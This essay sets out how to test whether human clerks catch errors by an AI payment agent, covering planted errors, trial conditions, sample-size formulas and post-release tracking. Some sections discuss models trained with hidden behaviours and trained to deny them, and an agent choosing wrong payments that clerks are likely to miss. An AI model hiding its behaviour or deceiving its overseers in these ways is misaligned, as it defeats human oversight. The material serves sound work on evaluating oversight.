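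Rarer errors might be even harder to catch. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) discusses experiments in which people search for targets such as weapons in luggage or tumours in scans. Making the targets rarer, with no other change, has raised the share that people miss from 10% to 30% or 40%. People can mostly still tell targets from harmless items just as well, but they require stronger evidence before they report a target.

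In a simple model of this, the clerk forms an impression of how suspicious each payment is. On a numerical scale, correct payments average 0 and wrong ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A clerk who rejects everything above 1 misses 16% of wrong payments and rejects 16% of correct ones. A clerk who raises the threshold to 1.5 because errors have become rare misses 31% of wrong payments and rejects 7% of correct ones.

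Practice before the trial can also shift the threshold. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, report that students missed 51.1% of cancerous blood cells when only 10% of the images showed one. A majority vote of seven students did no better. In a field experiment, the researchers kept the real share of cancerous cells at 20% but varied the share among extra images that came with feedback. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback images showed one. If clerks train on a batch full of errors, they will probably look more vigilant in the trial than they are at work.

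Feedback during the trial causes a similar problem. Halfway through their study, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how they had done, and the share of silent programming errors that people fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. Practice may explain some of the rise. Clerks in the trial should therefore get feedback only if they would get it at work, and researchers should vary the order of the tasks.

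A trial with a realistic error rate takes a lot of reviewing. If the agent gets one payment in 100 wrong, a clerk has to review 100 payments, on average, to encounter one error. One compromise is to run most of the trial at a 5% error rate and a smaller part at 1%, to see whether the tool's effect depends on the rate.

### Which errors to plant

The planted errors should also resemble the agent's real ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, and together they caught 93. In the seven that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake, so a test without such omissions would have given a perfect combined score. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how closely the planted errors match those in real papers.

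Tests can use both planted and natural errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) did this for an AI system that looks for mistakes in published AI research. The system found 60% of 90 planted mistakes, which let researchers count how many it missed. They also examined 316 problems it had reported in real papers and confirmed 263 of them (83.2%), which showed how often its reports were wrong.

Auditors could examine a few thousand past payments and reproduce the kinds of error they find, in similar proportions, in the payment trial. They would miss some kinds, so the trial should also include a few errors that nobody has seen yet but would be costly, such as a fraudulent change of bank details.

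### What each comparison isolates

Researchers should assign clerks to the conditions at random. They can test the agent alone and the automated check without any clerks.

| Condition | Compare it with | What the difference shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clerk alone | Clerk and agent | Whether the agent's work improves the clerk's results |
| Agent alone | Clerk and agent | Whether the clerk's review improves the agent's results |
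| Clerk and agent | Clerk, agent and tool | The tool's total effect |
| Clerk, agent and an uninformative explanation | Clerk, agent and tool | How much of the effect comes from the tool's content |
| Agent and an automated check | Clerk, agent and tool | Whether software would do the job better |

Trials often omit the condition in which the AI works alone, though it is the cheapest to run. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model had a median score of 76%, and those without one scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it, so the physicians failed to benefit from a system that was better at the task. Without the model's own score, the small difference between the two groups would have suggested that the model had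 little to offer.

The uninformative explanation works like a placebo pill. It should look as helpful as the real one and take as long to read, but add nothing that helps the clerk judge the payment. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, made this comparison while teaching people when to start claiming US Social Security benefits. They divided 189 participants equally among three groups. After each practice question, one group read a real explanation, for example that someone with a long lifespan should file later to get larger monthly payments. The second group read an uninformative one, for example that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The third saw only the correct answer.

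On a later test without help, the average error was 2.52 years with real explanations, 3.05 with empty ones and 2.87 with none. The error with real explanations was statistically significantly lower than with empty ones but not than with none, although people with real explanations did earn significantly larger bonuses for accuracy. Participants were equally satisfied with the agent whether its explanations were real or empty, so a satisfaction survey would not have detected the difference in error.

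That experiment measured learning, and every explanation accompanied a correct answer. In a test of oversight, an empty explanation might do harm, because earlier work cited by Shymanski and colleagues found that such explanations made people agree with an AI more. Or it might help by making clerks pause. Suppose clerks approve 70% of wrong payments without the tool, 60% with an empty explanation and 50% with the tool. Any extra text could then provide half of the tool's benefit.

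### The automated check as a rival

A tool that helps clerks may still be a poor use of money if software catches more errors without clerks. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. The payment trial should also include an automated check for comparison, such as a program that compares every payment with the invoice and the supplier's registered account.

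Researchers can study automated checks with little time or money. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model reviewed short AI-written financial briefs, and the researchers could set the error rate and tell the reviewer what it was. When the reviewer could look up only one figure in the original accounts, it caught a third of the planted errors. It chose to check the line with the error 32% of the time, about twice as often as random choice would.

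False alarms need as much attention as misses. Suppose a check catches 70% of wrong payments but also blocks 5% of correct ones. In 10,000 payments with 100 errors, it would stop 70 wrong payments and 495 correct ones. Litvak's test did not count false alarms, so its scores can't show which AI reviewer would be most useful.

People and software may also miss different things. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that AI reviewers of clinical notes were poor at noticing missing information, and that five kinds of remedy failed to fix this. The paper cites an earlier study in which physicians caught between a quarter and a third of planted errors, whether the errors were false statements or omissions. If the budget allows, a seventh condition should combine the clerk with the automated check, to test whether the clerk catches anything the check misses.

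### What to record

For every payment, researchers should record whether the clerk approved it, how long the decision took and how confident the clerk was. They should count wrong payments approved and correct payments rejected separately. If losses vary widely in size, they should also add up the money lost, since a tool that catches many small errors could still miss the expensive ones.

Time mainly shows how much an interface slows people down, but it can also help explain the results. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on programs whose silent errors they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they missed, though some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the errors. Confidence was similar in both cases, but it is still worth recording because a tool that makes people more confident when they miss an error could discourage anyone from checking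 again. More elaborate measurements added little in that study, since heart rate did not distinguish caught errors from missed ones and eye movements did not do so reliably.

A record of what clerks did can also show where the tool failed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* gives three conditions for noticing a problem: the information is available, the overseer detects it, and the overseer interprets it correctly. A clerk who never opened the invoice needs a different remedy from one who read the account number but didn't realise it was wrong.

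### How many people the trial needs

Suppose the researchers expect the tool to reduce overreliance from 70% to 50%. They want an 80% chance of detecting a fall that large, which statisticians call 80% power, and will accept a 5% chance of a false positive if the tool has no effect. If each clerk meets one planted error, the number of clerks in each condition is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

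The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.7 and p₂ = 0.5, the formula gives (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.21 + 0.25) ÷ 0.04 = 90.2, so the trial needs 91 clerks per condition.

Giving each clerk several errors reduces that number, but five errors from one clerk provide less information than one error from each of five clerks, because a careless person tends to miss several. If each clerk meets m errors and the correlation between two results from the same person is r, the number becomes:

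n for several errors = n × [1 + (m − 1) × r] ÷ m

If each clerk sees five errors and the correlation is 0.2, the test requires 90.2 × 1.8 ÷ 5 = 32.5, or 33 clerks per condition. With 20 errors each, it requires 22. Showing each clerk more errors cannot reduce the number below 19.

Using fewer clerks can mean more reviewing in total. If one payment in 100 contains an error, 33 clerks who each see five errors would review 16,500 payments per condition, while 91 clerks who each see one error would review 9,100. The five errors should also differ from one another, or the trial will measure how well people catch one particular mistake.

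Detecting smaller effects requires much larger trials. The researchers would need 385 clerks per condition with one error each, or 139 with five each, to distinguish the tool at 50% from the empty explanation at 60%. The study of Magentic-UI's redesigned action record had 12 participants. The researchers should also choose the main comparison before they see the results. If they made five independent comparisons and the tool had no effect on any, there would be a 23% chance of at least one false positive.

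### What zero failures can prove

Some errors are so harmful that even a low failure rate is unacceptable. Suppose clerks using the tool face 300 fraudulent payments and stop every one. If the true chance of missing one is p, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That is 5% when p is about 1%, so the result is still compatible with one miss in 100. By the same calculation, zero failures in n independent trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 ÷ n. Showing that clerks miss fewer than one in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 fraudulent payments without a miss.

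The 300 trials must be independent. If ten clerks each face 30 fraudulent payments and the correlation is again 0.2, the 300 trials provide about as much information as 44 independent ones, and the true rate could be almost 7%.

All 300 outputs must also be wrong. If one payment in 100 has an error, a batch of 300 contains about three errors. Clerks who catch all three could still have an overreliance of up to 63%, so a company that reports "no incidents in 300 payments" has learned very little about its clerks' overreliance.

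### Testing auditors' tools on planted faults

Tools for expert auditors, such as the natural language autoencoder, need a different kind of trial because auditors use them to look for faults in the model itself. Researchers train a model to have a hidden fault, then measure how often auditors find it with and without the tool. They call such a model a "model organism", a term borrowed from biology.

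In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. The auditor was an AI agent that could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses about the hidden behaviour was right.

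With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied openings for the target to complete, without looking at the target's activations. Some tools found the right evidence, but the agent didn't use them enough, couldn't pick out the useful parts or failed to turn them into a correct guess. Every target had a hidden behaviour, so the test could not measure how often a tool would lead an auditor to wrongly report one in a normal model.

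Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Tools that read or alter activations raised the win rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but made almost no difference on models that had learned theirs from example conversations.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in any military discussion. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. One tool, a model that answers questions about another model's activations, identified the habit 41.1% of the time on average. When new models learned the habits by imitating the outputs of the first ones, the figure was 16.3%. An auditor's tool could therefore look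 good or bad depending on which models the researchers built.

Narrow training seems to be part of the reason. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found obvious signs of the planted fault in the activations of 33 such models, even when they were processing unrelated text. A fault that arose during ordinary training, amid millions of unrelated examples, would probably leave fainter signs.

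Karvonen and colleagues provide the best evidence that tools that help auditors find planted faults may not help with behaviour that nobody planted. In their tests on such behaviour, the natural language autoencoder did not help, and neither did two other tools that had worked on planted faults. The tools changed the AI predictor's answers, but they missed the relevant information or misled the predictor often enough to cancel out the cases where they helped.

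Planted faults are still useful because researchers know what the fault is. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking that a model with a planted fault shows it reliably, keeps its general abilities, and otherwise writes and processes text like a normal model. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models built in many ways. A sensible trial would also include normal models with no planted fault, and some models with natural faults whose causes researchers have confirmed by experiment.

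### Testing against a model that misleads

Suppose the payment tool passes its trial, and clerks who use it catch 95% of the agent's ordinary mistakes. Those mistakes weren't chosen to get past a clerk, whereas an agent trying to get a wrong payment approved would choose errors it expected clerks to miss.

If an AI agent could draft 20 wrong payments, each with an independent 5% chance of fooling a clerk, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would fool the clerk. If the agent could also predict which one, it would need to submit only that payment. The 95% detection rate would then no longer describe the tool's performance, even if the tool were as good as before.

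A separate test should give an adversary the tool and a reason to defeat it. Researchers could pay fraud specialists for each wrong payment that clerks approve, or train a model to get such payments approved, much as OpenAI trained the "sneaky" role in its prover-verifier game to make wrong answers convincing. The adversary should have time to practise against the display, and the researchers should report the result for the most successful method as well as the average. The test must run on a copy of the payment system that can't move real money.

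*AuditBench* shows why testing tools only on easier cases is not enough. Sheshadri and colleagues used two methods to train their models not to confess, and the stronger one punished confessions directly. On models that had learned from example conversations, even the best tools lost most of their benefit after the stronger training. Some tools that had helped the auditor on easier models hurt its performance on harder ones.

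An agent that writes its own explanation can include whatever will persuade the clerk, but it has less control over a copy of the invoice that other software retrieves from the supplier. Passing a test against an adversary shows only that the interface withstood the methods the adversary thought of, so it supports a narrower claim than the trial on ordinary mistakes.

### Checklists and experiments as proof of compliance

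A provider that must comply with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will want something cheaper than the methods above. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* compares checklists with experiments. An auditor using a checklist confirms that the overseer has heard about automation bias, has received adequate training and has a stop button. In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers measure whether they detect and correct bad outputs.

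A checklist is quick, and a small company can afford it. But an accounts department could meet every item while its clerks approve 70% of wrong payments. An experiment would reveal that, but it requires expertise in research methods, and its results may not apply to another workplace. Some requirements are hard to test by either method. Fairness, for example, has several definitions, and a system can't satisfy all of them at once. If standards stay vague, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since a company can always justify its choices afterwards.

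The paper suggests combining checklists with experiments, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. But a clear checklist result can still be misleading. It would be better instead to require an experiment wherever a missed error could cause serious harm, and to use the checklist only for features that an inspector can verify by using them.

A large provider could afford such a trial. If each payment takes two minutes to review, a trial with 91 clerks in each of two conditions and 100 payments per clerk would take about 607 hours of clerks' time. The provider could spread that cost over all its customers, who would then need only a smaller test with their own staff.

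*Keeping an Eye on AI* helps with deciding who should notice what, which neither method covers well. It separates the work from its oversight and divides oversight into three layers. In the payment example, a clerk would stop individual payments, a developer would look for patterns across thousands of them, and a compliance officer would enforce the rules. For each layer, a template lists who monitors which signals, how they assess the risk, and what they can do about it.

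The framework paper fills in its template for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, this revealed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Checking only that an overseer existed would have missed this. However, these were written exercises, and they do not show that organisations that use the template suffer less harm.

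### What to track after release

No trial covers everything that will happen in use. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, so assessment has to continue while the agent is working. There is also reason to repeat at least part of the trial after a change of staff or a major update, since a new version of the agent may make different mistakes.

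The company should track how often the agent is wrong, how many wrong payments clerks approve, how many correct ones they reject and how long reviews take. Approval rates alone won't reveal the errors that got through. Auditors can look for those in a random sample of approved payments, but if one approved payment in 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of containing an error. The audit should therefore include extra checks on large payments and new suppliers, and the company should investigate every complaint from a supplier who wasn't paid.

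In another method, airport X-ray machines sometimes add a fake image of a gun or explosive to the image of a real bag, and display a message that it was fake as soon as the screener reports it. Screeners whose monthly scores fall below a set standard have to retrain. Accounting software could test clerks in the same way with fake payments, provided it cancelled any they approved.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that such test items can also improve performance. Students searching for a rare T among Ls found more of the real Ts when the researchers added displays that always contained one. In a later experiment with two possible targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often the test items contained it. Fake payments with wrong amounts might therefore do little to help clerks notice a changed bank account,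 so the company would need to vary the errors and update them as the agent's mistakes change.

Clerks' skills also need tracking. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that people who rely on an AI system get less practice and may lose the expertise they need to oversee it. The company could occasionally have clerks prepare a batch of payments without the agent and compare their error rate with what it was before they started using the agent.
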